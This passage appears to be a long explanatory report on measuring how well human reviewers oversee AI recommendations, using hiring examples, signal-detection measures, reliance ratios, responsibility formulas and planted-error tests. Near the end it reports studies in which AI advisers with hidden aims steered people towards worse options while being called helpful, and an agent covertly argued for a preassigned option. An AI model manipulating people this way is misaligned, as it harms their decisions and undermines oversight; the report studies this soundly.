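The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is 0 for someone who overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often, and about 2 for someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms. The criterion (c) is how doubtful a recommendation has to seem before the reviewer overrides it, measured from the point midway between the peaks. A reviewer with a positive c needs strong evidence to override, while one with a negative c overrides readily. Many papers call the criterion "response bias", which is unrelated to bias between groups.

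An employer needs to measure both sensitivity and criterion because problems with each have different remedies. A recruiter with low sensitivity may need better information or more time per file. A recruiter with a high criterion may recognise doubtful rejections but leave them alone because every override requires a written justification. Telling recruiters to be more suspicious would lower their criterion, producing more hits and more false alarms, but would not make them better at distinguishing right rejections from wrong ones.

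Reviewers may also notice errors that they don't override, so counting overrides can miss some of what they detect. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes both detecting wrong outputs and overriding them among the things to measure. An employer could ask recruiters to mark every rejection they doubt, including those they let stand. If a recruiter marks many of the errors but reverses few, the employer should look at its own rules and targets before sending the recruiter for training.

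### Scoring the recruiter

In a simplified version of the hiring example, all 450 of the system's recommendations to interview are right. Of its 550 rejections, 50 are wrong, and all 50 are of people from group B. The recruiter reverses 20 of the wrong rejections and 50 of the right ones, with the 50 split evenly between the groups.

| | Recruiter reverses | Recruiter confirms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong rejections | 20 hits | 30 misses |
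| 500 right rejections | 50 false alarms | 450 correct confirmations |

The hit rate is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, so

d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.10) = −0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.03

c = −½(−0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.77

The recruiter has some ability to tell wrong rejections from right ones, and wants fairly strong evidence before reversing one.

The recruiter's changes make the outcome fairer but less accurate. The employer now interviews 275 people from A and 245 from B, so the selection gap falls from 10 points to 6. The system alone made 50 wrong decisions. The recruiter leaves 30 of those and adds 50 new ones, for a total of 80.

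Both results are possible because every hit helps someone from B, while the false alarms add equally to both groups and so don't change the gap. If all 50 false alarms had been in B, the employer would have interviewed 54% of B and 50% of A, reversing the gap.

The next table keeps the recruiter's sensitivity at 1.03 and changes only the criterion.

| Criterion (c) | Wrong rejections reversed, of 50 | Right rejections reversed, of 500 | Wrong decisions | Selection gap |
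|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 152 | 167 | 3 points |
| 0.77 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 6 points |
| 2.24 | 2 | 1 | 49 | almost 10 points |

A recruiter with this sensitivity would make the fewest wrong decisions at a criterion of 2.24. At that criterion, the recruiter would reverse only three or four rejections a month, which would leave the system's bias almost unchanged. An employer that wanted both a small gap and few errors would have to improve the recruiter's sensitivity or the software.

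Counting wrong decisions treats all errors as equally bad, but an employer may disagree. At a criterion of 0.77, the recruiter gets interviews for 20 qualified people but also interviews 50 unqualified ones. This is worthwhile if turning away a qualified person is more than 2.5 times as bad as holding a wasted interview, as many rejected applicants would say it is.

### When overriding raises accuracy

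The recruiter made decisions less accurate because most of the reversals were mistakes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the accounting behind this for choices with two options, such as interview or reject. As shares of all decisions,

system's accuracy = right recommendations accepted + right recommendations overridden

final accuracy = right recommendations accepted + wrong recommendations overridden

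Subtracting the first line from the second gives

final accuracy − system's accuracy = wrong recommendations overridden − right recommendations overridden

Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations are wrong. Of the 70 recommendations the recruiter overrode, 20 (29%) were wrong.

Even that is not enough when there are more than two options, because a reviewer can override a wrong recommendation and still decide wrongly. For example, a doctor may replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

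The rule is harder to satisfy when the system is more accurate. The recruiter is four times as likely to reverse a wrong rejection as a right one (40% compared with 10%), so more than half of the reversals will be correct only if more than 20% of the system's rejections are wrong. In the example, only 9% are. If an employer replaced poor software with better software, the recruiter's reversals could therefore start to do more harm than good, even if the recruiter judged files as well as before.

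Even the most skilled reviewer will lower accuracy by overriding more than twice as many recommendations as the system gets wrong, because more than half of those overrides must be mistakes. If the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, overriding more than 100 recommendations makes the decisions less accurate than accepting them all.

Below the limit, the number of overrides is a poor measure of how well someone reviews decisions. A recruiter who reversed 70 rejections could have caught all 50 errors and made 20 new ones, leaving 20 wrong decisions. Another could have reversed 70 correct rejections, leaving 120 wrong decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. The person's final accuracy could be anything from 40% to 100%. A regulator who treats frequent agreement as a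 sign of rubber-stamping, or an employer who sets a minimum number of overrides, is relying on a figure that either excellent or terrible review could produce. The override rate also doesn't show how much the reviewer determined the outcome, which measures of causal responsibility estimate.

### Why unfairness is harder to score

An employer needs to know whether each applicant is qualified to score a reviewer's accuracy. Scoring how well a reviewer detects unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues point out. Suppose a recruiter reports a system as unfair when it errs equally often about two groups but selects a larger share of the better-qualified group. The report is a hit if the standard is equal selection rates and a false alarm if the standard is equal error rates.

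Choosing a standard may still not settle individual cases. In the original hiring example, the system wrongly rejects 45 more qualified people from B than from A, but nobody can identify which 45 it rejected because of the bias. The simplified example avoids this difficulty only because all the errors are in one group.

One solution is to score judgments about a whole set of decisions. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, saying that the biased hiring algorithm favoured German applicants would count as a hit, and saying the same of the fair algorithm would count as a false alarm. Scored this way, the participants' answers give a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a criterion of about 0.7, close to the imaginary recruiter's. These figures describe the participants as a group, since each person judged only one version of the algorithm.

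Another solution is to give reviewers a rule that determines the right decision in each case, as Jakob and colleagues did for decisions about pay rises, but few reviewers have such a rule in their jobs.

### The same accuracy with a different criterion

Benk and Miller (2026) found in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* that changes to a screen can shift a reviewer's criterion without affecting accuracy. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group got help examining the evidence but no recommendation.

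Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People in all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. The group that examined the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as people without AI, but took 49 seconds per decision on average, compared with 29 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

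Benk and Miller compare the task to that of a forensic analyst deciding whether a suspect matches the evidence. An analyst with a lower criterion will miss fewer guilty people but accuse more innocent ones. A police force that compared two screens only on accuracy might judge them equally good even though one led to more false accusations.

A hit in this experiment meant spotting a theme, so the criterion does not measure how readily people overrode the AI. The conclusion that experts are just as susceptible also goes beyond the evidence. The participants were members of the public, and greater knowledge of the task improved their sensitivity but did not change their criterion. Professionals who make the same kind of decision every day may have more settled standards.

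### Measuring appropriate reliance

Like many of the Wisconsin judges, someone who agrees with a system may have reached the same answer without it. To tell whether people rely on advice, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have them decide first, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. They count only cases in which the first decision and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

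relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice / times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer / times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both ratios. The ratios separate refusing good advice from giving in to bad advice, two failures that a single accuracy figure combines.

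Schemmer and colleagues tested 200 people on whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI classified half of them correctly. Without explanations, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct advice 30% of the time (relative AI reliance). People whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 72% of the time (relative self-reliance). The researchers interpret the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But people switched to wrong advice the other 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. They seem to have kept their first answer in most cases, whether the AI was right or wrong.

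When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. This suggests that people had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, although the increase in switching to right advice was only just statistically significant. With the highlighting, people and AI together were not significantly more accurate than people alone.

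A single score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people distinguish right advice from wrong. If a system is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their score. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, but there was no clear sign that they helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

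Schemmer and colleagues' ratios also assume that the first decision is the person's own. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose imaginary patients with help from an AI. One version of the AI had learned from data with too many cases of dengue fever. The researchers realised during the study that earlier advice could influence the diagnoses people made before seeing the next piece of advice. Someone who has learned from an AI to overdiagnose dengue will make the same diagnosis as the AI before seeing its advice, and the ratios leave out cases where the two agree.

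Outside the laboratory, reviewers may not make a recordable decision before they see the system's advice. Most recruiters see the score when they open the file. An employer could ask them to judge before seeing the advice, but that changes the task it wants to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Of these, 20 used tasks with two or more steps, and 20 had participants without relevant expertise. Eight also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched their answers. Neither measure shows whether the advice was right.

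### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

A reviewer can follow a system about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often a reviewer follows the system from how well they choose when to follow it. They take the cases where the reviewer's own judgment differs from the system's recommendation, and define the reliance level as the share in which the reviewer follows the system.

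Suppose a recruiter and a system disagree about 100 applicants. The system is right in 60 cases and the recruiter in the other 40, and the files contain enough information to tell which is right each time. An ideal decision-maker would get all 100 right. Someone who always followed the system would get 60 right, so good judgment about when to follow it could produce up to 40 more correct decisions.

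The recruiter follows the system 70 times. The best possible result at that reliance level is 90 right decisions, because at least 10 of the recommendations followed must be wrong. In fact the recruiter gets only 66 right. Guo and colleagues would divide the loss as follows:

reliance loss = (100 − 90) / 40 = 25%

discrimination loss = (90 − 66) / 40 = 60%

The recruiter follows the system slightly too often, but loses much more by following it in the wrong cases, so telling them to trust it less would not help much.

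The distinction resembles the one between criterion and sensitivity, but Guo and colleagues measure losses in whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as money or missed candidates. Their measure therefore records only a small loss when a reviewer follows the system too often but their own judgment is about equally good. The employer must first put a value on each kind of mistake.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

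These results depend on an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved. Guo and colleagues mainly used a method that tends to overestimate this, which makes real people look worse at choosing cases. They report that a more cautious method supported the same conclusions.

### People and AI compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

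| People with AI, compared with | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| – in tasks that involved decisions | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that involved creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| – where people alone did better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| – where AI alone did better than people alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better, working with it improved people's accuracy but didn't bring them up to its level. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Since people with the AI were right less often than the AI alone, they must have overridden more right recommendations than wrong ones. In a similar experiment with pictures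 of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review would be least useful where many organisations introduce it, after buying software they expect to outperform their staff. The explanation is untested, but the pattern is strong across the experiments.

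The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has improved much since then, so it presumably outperforms its reviewers more often now. The analysis also covers only performance on the tasks researchers chose to study, and does not address other reasons for human review, such as accountability.

Reviewers can make estimates worse by adjusting them, even when they know how large the system's errors usually are. Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs) describes their experiment, in which 292 students at the Swiss university ETH predicted how well other people had done on a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

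The students' adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. They also adjusted estimates with large errors less often, and by smaller amounts, than those with small errors. The students had only a short profile of each person, so if someone had done much worse than their profile suggested, both the students and the model would have overestimated that person's performance. Sele and Chugunova also found that people were more willing to use the model, by 7 percentage points, when they could adjust its estimates. Human review may therefore help an organisation get its staff to accept a system without improving the system's decisions.

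More recent work gives somewhat more reason for hope. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people were given the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, it is hard to see how people could learn in which cases the AI was better than they were.

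When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but the data were also compatible with no benefit. In three experiments with more detailed data, people learned to follow an AI that outperformed them only when the task gave them useful clues.

None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the difference may have another cause. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other features of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. Even if feedback does help, recruiters rarely get feedback about the people they reject.

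### Planting errors on purpose

An employer can make up for the missing feedback by planting cases with known answers. Airports do this with the screeners who check X-ray images of luggage. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The screener then learns that it was a test. This lets the airport measure how often screeners catch a threat that almost never occurs naturally, and it gives screeners practice and feedback.

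To test the recruiter, the employer could invent applicants who clearly meet the requirements, mark their applications as rejected by the system and mix them with the day's files. It would then count how many of these rejections the recruiter reversed, and remove the invented applicants before any invitations went out. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used this kind of test. It gives a hit rate, but calculating the testers' sensitivity would also require knowing how often they refused harmless commands.

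A test therefore needs planted cases in which the system is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without them, although its reviewers were AI models, not people. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against several requirements. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how much detail the recommending AI gave about its own checks.

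The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors on average, however detailed the account was. A test containing only errors would not have shown that the most susceptible model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when there was no account, and 96% when the account was most detailed. Its criterion had shifted so far that it rejected nearly everything. The two most advanced models barely changed as the account became more detailed.

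The test also needs enough cases. If the employer plants 10 wrong rejections a month and the recruiter reverses 40% of them, the margin of error after five months is about 14 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing it to 10 points takes about 92 planted cases, or a little over nine months. Planting all 92 in one month would be faster but would raise the share of wrong rejections from 9% to 22%. A recruiter who kept finding errors would probably become more suspicious, so the test would change the criterion it was meant to measure.

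Planted cases can also reveal a reviewer's own bias. The employer could take a set of qualified applications, randomly give each one a name that suggests group A or group B, and mark them all as rejected. Suppose the recruiter reverses 25 of 50 rejections for A and 15 of 50 for B. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 25, so the employer would have some reason to think that the recruiter corrects the system's errors less readily for people from B.

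These tests measure only whether reviewers catch the errors someone thought to plant, which tend to be more obvious than real ones. A recruiter who notices when the system underrates an obviously qualified applicant may still miss the many borderline cases. A recruiter who does well on single files may also fail to notice that the system is slightly harsher towards everyone in group B. To test that, the employer would have to lower one group's scores throughout a past month's files and see whether anyone reported it.

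## Measuring how much the human determines the outcome

An employer should know how much a reviewer determines the final outcomes before holding the reviewer responsible for them. Tests with planted errors measure only how well the reviewer tells right recommendations from wrong ones. Causal responsibility measures the reviewer's influence as the share of an outcome's variation that comes from the human and not from the automation. Researchers can estimate it with a formula from information theory, or by changing what a system recommends and measuring how much people's decisions change.

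### Entropy and the responsibility measure

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed the formula. It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If a decision is "yes" with probability p, its entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A decision that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit. A decision that is yes 90% of the time is easier to predict and has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one that is always yes has an entropy of 0. The responsibility measure is a ratio of two entropies:

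responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final outcome, and Y is all the automation's variables: the data it takes in, its analysis and the action it selects. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows what the automation did, and H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Douer and Meyer attribute this remaining uncertainty to the human. The measure is 0 if the automation's variables completely determine the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of them.

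Suppose a system recommends yes and no equally often, and a person reverses 5% of its recommendations at random. The final decisions are still half yes and half no, so H(Z) is 1. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with 95% confidence, so

H(Z | Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

The person's responsibility is therefore about 0.29, though this is not the share of decisions the person made. It is higher than the 5% reversal rate because nobody can predict which recommendations the person will reverse, and even rare surprises add considerable entropy.

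A person who ignores the system and decides by coin toss gets the highest possible score, 1, even though the decisions have nothing to do with the case. Always doing the opposite of what the system recommends scores 0, the same as always obeying it, because the recommendation determines the outcome either way.

How much a person influences the outcome is therefore different from how good their decisions are. In the simplified hiring example, the system recommends 450 applicants and rejects 550, 50 of them wrongly. The table shows three recruiters who each reverse 70 rejections. Their responsibility is calculated from the recommendations and final decisions alone.

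| Reversals that were right | Reversals that were wrong | Wrong decisions left | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 50 | 80 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 70 | 120 | 0.30 |

An employer could calculate these scores from an ordinary log, but to tell the best recruiters from the worst, it would also need to know how many errors each one caught.

The measure also averages over all decisions regardless of their stakes. A person who reversed one recommendation in 1,000 would score about 0.01, even if that reversal prevented a disaster.

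### Why human responsibility is often low

Douer and Meyer applied their model to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. A human operator has independent information about each object and always makes the final decision on whether to attack. The model assumes that the operator is rational, knows how good the automation is and wants the same outcomes as its designers.

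An operator who has the final word often still has little causal responsibility for the outcome. The operator's responsibility is below 20% when the automation's sensitivity (its ability to tell targets from other objects) is more than double the operator's, and close to 0 when it is more than triple. The operator could overrule every recommendation but has little reason to, because the automation is usually better at identifying targets.

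When the operator and the weapon have the same sensitivity, the operator's responsibility is about 40–60% if both are good at the task and 60–80% if both are poor at it. In this model, responsibility is the same whether the operator approves each attack beforehand or can only stop attacks that the weapon has begun, because the same information is available in both cases. The model leaves out time, however, and the difference could matter a great deal in practice because an operator may have only seconds to stop an attack.

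An operator's responsibility can rise when their priorities differ from the designers'. If the operator weighs mistakes very differently, for example by treating an attack on a civilian as far worse, they should rely less on the automation even when it is much more accurate. When the automation is three times as sensitive as the operator, this difference raises the operator's responsibility from under 10% to 40–50%. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who cares more than the software company about wrongly rejecting qualified people should follow the software less.

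Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". This is right if the aim is to give the human a large influence on the outcome. But a low score is not necessarily a fault, because in this model it results from an ideal operator making the best use of a good system. An operator who tried to have more influence would make worse decisions.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

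Real people are not ideal operators, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did and how responsible they felt. In the first experiment, 60 students in Tel Aviv inspected items from an imaginary factory, each shown as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green signal showed how an automated system had classified the item. After each decision, students learned whether they had been right.

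Half the students had an easy version of the task, in which they could classify about 87% of items correctly from height alone. The other half had a harder version, in which they could classify about 69% correctly that way. Every student used two systems, one right 87% of the time and the other 69%. The researchers calculated how much responsibility an ideal person would have in each situation, then used the students' decisions to measure how much they actually had.

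| Student's accuracy without the system | System's accuracy | Calculated responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the students' behaviour fairly well, except when students with the harder task had the better system. These students should have followed the system almost all the time, but they kept nearly four times the ideal amount of responsibility. As a result, their sensitivity was 2.0, whereas copying the signal would have given them 2.3. Douer and Meyer think they overestimated their own ability compared with the system's.

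The students also rated their own contribution from 1 to 7, and their ratings rose and fell with their measured responsibility. Those with the harder task, for example, gave themselves 2.5 with the better system and 4.3 with the worse one. But how good the system had seemed affected the ratings most, more than how much the student had actually contributed. The ratings show only that students knew when they had contributed more and when less, because a 2.5 can't be converted into a percentage.

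This task was much simpler than reviewing applications. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), an early demonstration of the model, was also limited to simple automation and one type of failure. The formula assumes that systems and their reviewers stay the same, but in practice both change over time. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at intervals to see whether it settles.

### Agreement without influence

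Calculating responsibility from a log has a more basic problem. Suppose a recruiter never sees the system's recommendations. Half the applicants are qualified, the recruiter and the system each judge 90% of them correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of applicants because they are usually both right. The recruiter's responsibility, calculated from recommendations and decisions, is only 0.68, even though the system had no influence.

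In the full formula, Y includes the data that the system takes in. If the recruiter and the system read the same CV, and the recruiter's decision follows entirely from it, the recruiter's responsibility is therefore 0. The formula measures the human's unique contribution, which is the part that could not be predicted from Y. This is useful for deciding whether a person adds anything to a system, but it cannot show whether the system changed the person's mind.

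Experiments can measure how much a system's recommendation changes people's decisions. In trials with American judges, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a recommendation. Researchers can also randomly vary what the system recommends. If the same kind of case gets a "yes" half the time and a "no" the other half, any systematic difference in people's decisions must come from the recommendation.

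An employer could mix 200 invented, borderline applications into a recruiter's files over several weeks and randomly choose 100 for the software to recommend. If the recruiter chose 70 of the 100 recommended applicants and 40 of the other 100, the recommendation would have raised the selection rate by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

### An agent with a randomly chosen preference

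Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran an experiment of this kind for Anthropic in 2026 (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). They wanted to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026). The 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each used an AI agent to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end an advice program for farmers.

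In the study described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), participants had to make four analytical choices before making a recommendation. They decided whether to measure harvests per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use, whether to assess all the member farms or only those in the program, and whether to give larger producers more weight. Both options were defensible for each choice. For each of these choices and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants did not know that its preference had been assigned in advance.

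Participants took the agent's favoured option in 86% of the analytical choices. Without the agent's influence, they would have done so 50% of the time, even if one option was much more popular. For example, if 80% of people preferred option A regardless of the agent, 80% would agree with an agent that favoured A and 20% with one that favoured B, which averages to 50%.

If participants followed the agent equally often whether it favoured A or B, 86% chose A when the agent favoured A and 14% chose A when it favoured B. Changing the agent's preference therefore had a large effect, shifting their choices by 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points.

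The effect on the final recommendation was weaker, at 17 points, and chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about 7% of the time. But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analysis with only 50 people can exaggerate how predictable they are, but it is plausible that choosing the measure and the method partly determines the answer.

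According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the analytical choices. In 39% of them, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

Unlike ordinary agents, this one had instructions to argue for one side, so the 86% may overstate everyday influence. The participants were also new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in data analysis. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, points out that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence when a task matters to them or the advice conflicts with their leanings. A recruiter with strong preferences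 about applicants might resist more than these analysts did, though resistance based on prejudice would not improve hiring decisions.

### Can people tell how much control they had?

Afterwards, more than half the participants in the Anthropic study rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not simply forgotten what happened.

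Some of them may have been aware of the agent's influence. People asked to justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying where they heard them. Participants who rated the final recommendation as their own may also have been partly right, because that was where the agent's direct effect was weakest. Still, the results show that a reviewer's written reasons can look independent when most of the choices behind them followed the system.

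Professional experience may make people less willing to admit that they were influenced. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which researchers manipulated the asking prices that estate agents and students saw before they valued a house. The prices swayed both groups about equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment. In the JRC's experiment on hiring and lending, professionals' reports of how much they relied on the AI were unrelated to how much they followed it.

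The students in Tel Aviv judged their contribution more accurately, perhaps because they could see the rectangle and the system's signal separately and found out after each item whether they had been right. An agent influences people through arguments, which are harder to separate from one's own thinking once accepted, and the analysts' choices had no right answer to learn from. A recruiter who reads a score next to a written summary of the applicant is probably closer to the analysts. If that recruiter tells an auditor "I decide every case myself", the auditor has learned the recruiter's impression of their own role, and would need something like the coin-toss test to find out whether it is true.

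### When influence is a loss of control

Changing one's mind because of advice is often a good use of control. A recruiter who invites an applicant after the software points out an overlooked licence on the CV has been influenced and has made a better decision. The agent in the Anthropic study seems to have helped in this way too. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of analyses done without the AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. If the analysts in the two groups were comparable, refusing the agent's help to stay independent would have been a mistake.

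Both options were defensible, so participants did not make a mistake by choosing the agent's. But a coin flip settled most of the choices, and the reports presented them as the analyst's judgment. This makes tracing harder, because the person who signed the report may never have considered why the analysis went one way and not the other. Ordinary agents have preferences too. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use that agent, their reports may agree because of it, and readers may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

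An AI's influence is more clearly a loss of human control when its bad advice sways people as much as its good advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people, in which some AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. These advisers shifted people's preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful, so feeling helped is no better a guide to how much control people have than feeling in control.

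Human oversight depends on whether people can recognise advice they should reject. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that among 20 professionals doing a data-science task with an agent, those who delegated more of the work completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they finished less.

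The employer could look for the same ability by adding clearly qualified and clearly unqualified applicants to the coin-toss test. If the software's recommendation raised a recruiter's interview rate by 30 percentage points for borderline applicants but hardly changed it for clear ones, the recruiter would be using the software mainly as a tie-breaker. Some of the software's bias would still affect who was interviewed. If the software's recommendation rate for borderline applicants were 10 points lower for group B than for group A, the recruiter's interview rate for them would be about 3 points lower for group B, even if the recruiter had no bias of their own.

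## Changes to the review task that have been tested

If recruiters pass on the software's bias, an employer can try to fix the software or change how recruiters review its recommendations. For example, it could explain each recommendation, make recruiters judge a file before they see the score, tell them how past decisions turned out, or give them more time. Researchers have tested many such changes, though seldom in a workplace.

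### Explanations and disclosures of bias

An explanation shows which features of a case pushed the system towards its recommendation. If recruiters could see that the software had marked someone down for being a woman, they could discount that part of the score. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people correct for bias in this way, and whether they still help when the bias operates through a proxy.

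In one experiment, 350 people saw recommendations from a biased AI and predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's college instead, and the AI marked down applicants from women's colleges. In every set of ten profiles, the AI accepted three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also got a bar chart showing how much each feature counted for or against the applicant.

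Participants were more likely to recognise that the AI was unfair when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed college. In both versions, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women than those who did not.

Participants' written comments suggest why. Those who saw no explanations relied on their own opinions of the colleges, while some who saw explanations adopted the AI's opinion. One of them wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". In the gender version, some tried to ignore gender but agreed with a rejection because the other bars in the explanation also looked bad. Explanations made decisions more accurate, but the researchers had built the data so that women repaid loans less often, and copying the AI's bias could therefore raise accuracy.

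After the first ten profiles, the researchers disclosed the bias. They told participants that the AI had accepted 60% of men and 40% of women, and that the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. In the college version, some participants also saw which colleges had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

Among people who saw no explanations, learning about the bias alone had no significant effect. Those who also learned about the colleges rated the AI as less fair but did not make fairer decisions. People who saw explanations accepted more women after the disclosure, and in the college version this significantly narrowed the gap between women's and men's acceptance rates. But people who had both explanations and disclosures did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither, so the disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm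 from the explanations.

Some participants trusted the AI even after the disclosure. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others may have wanted to help but not known whom to help, since they saw applicants one at a time. Similarly, the recruiter in the hiring example could know that the software underrates group B and still not know which of its 300 rejected applicants to invite.

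Warnings about errors may work better than disclosures about groups. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found across three experiments with medical decisions that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Emphasising the risk of error helped more than stating the AI's accuracy, although "wrong 10% of the time" and "right 90% of the time" mean the same thing.

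### A smaller gap without better judgment

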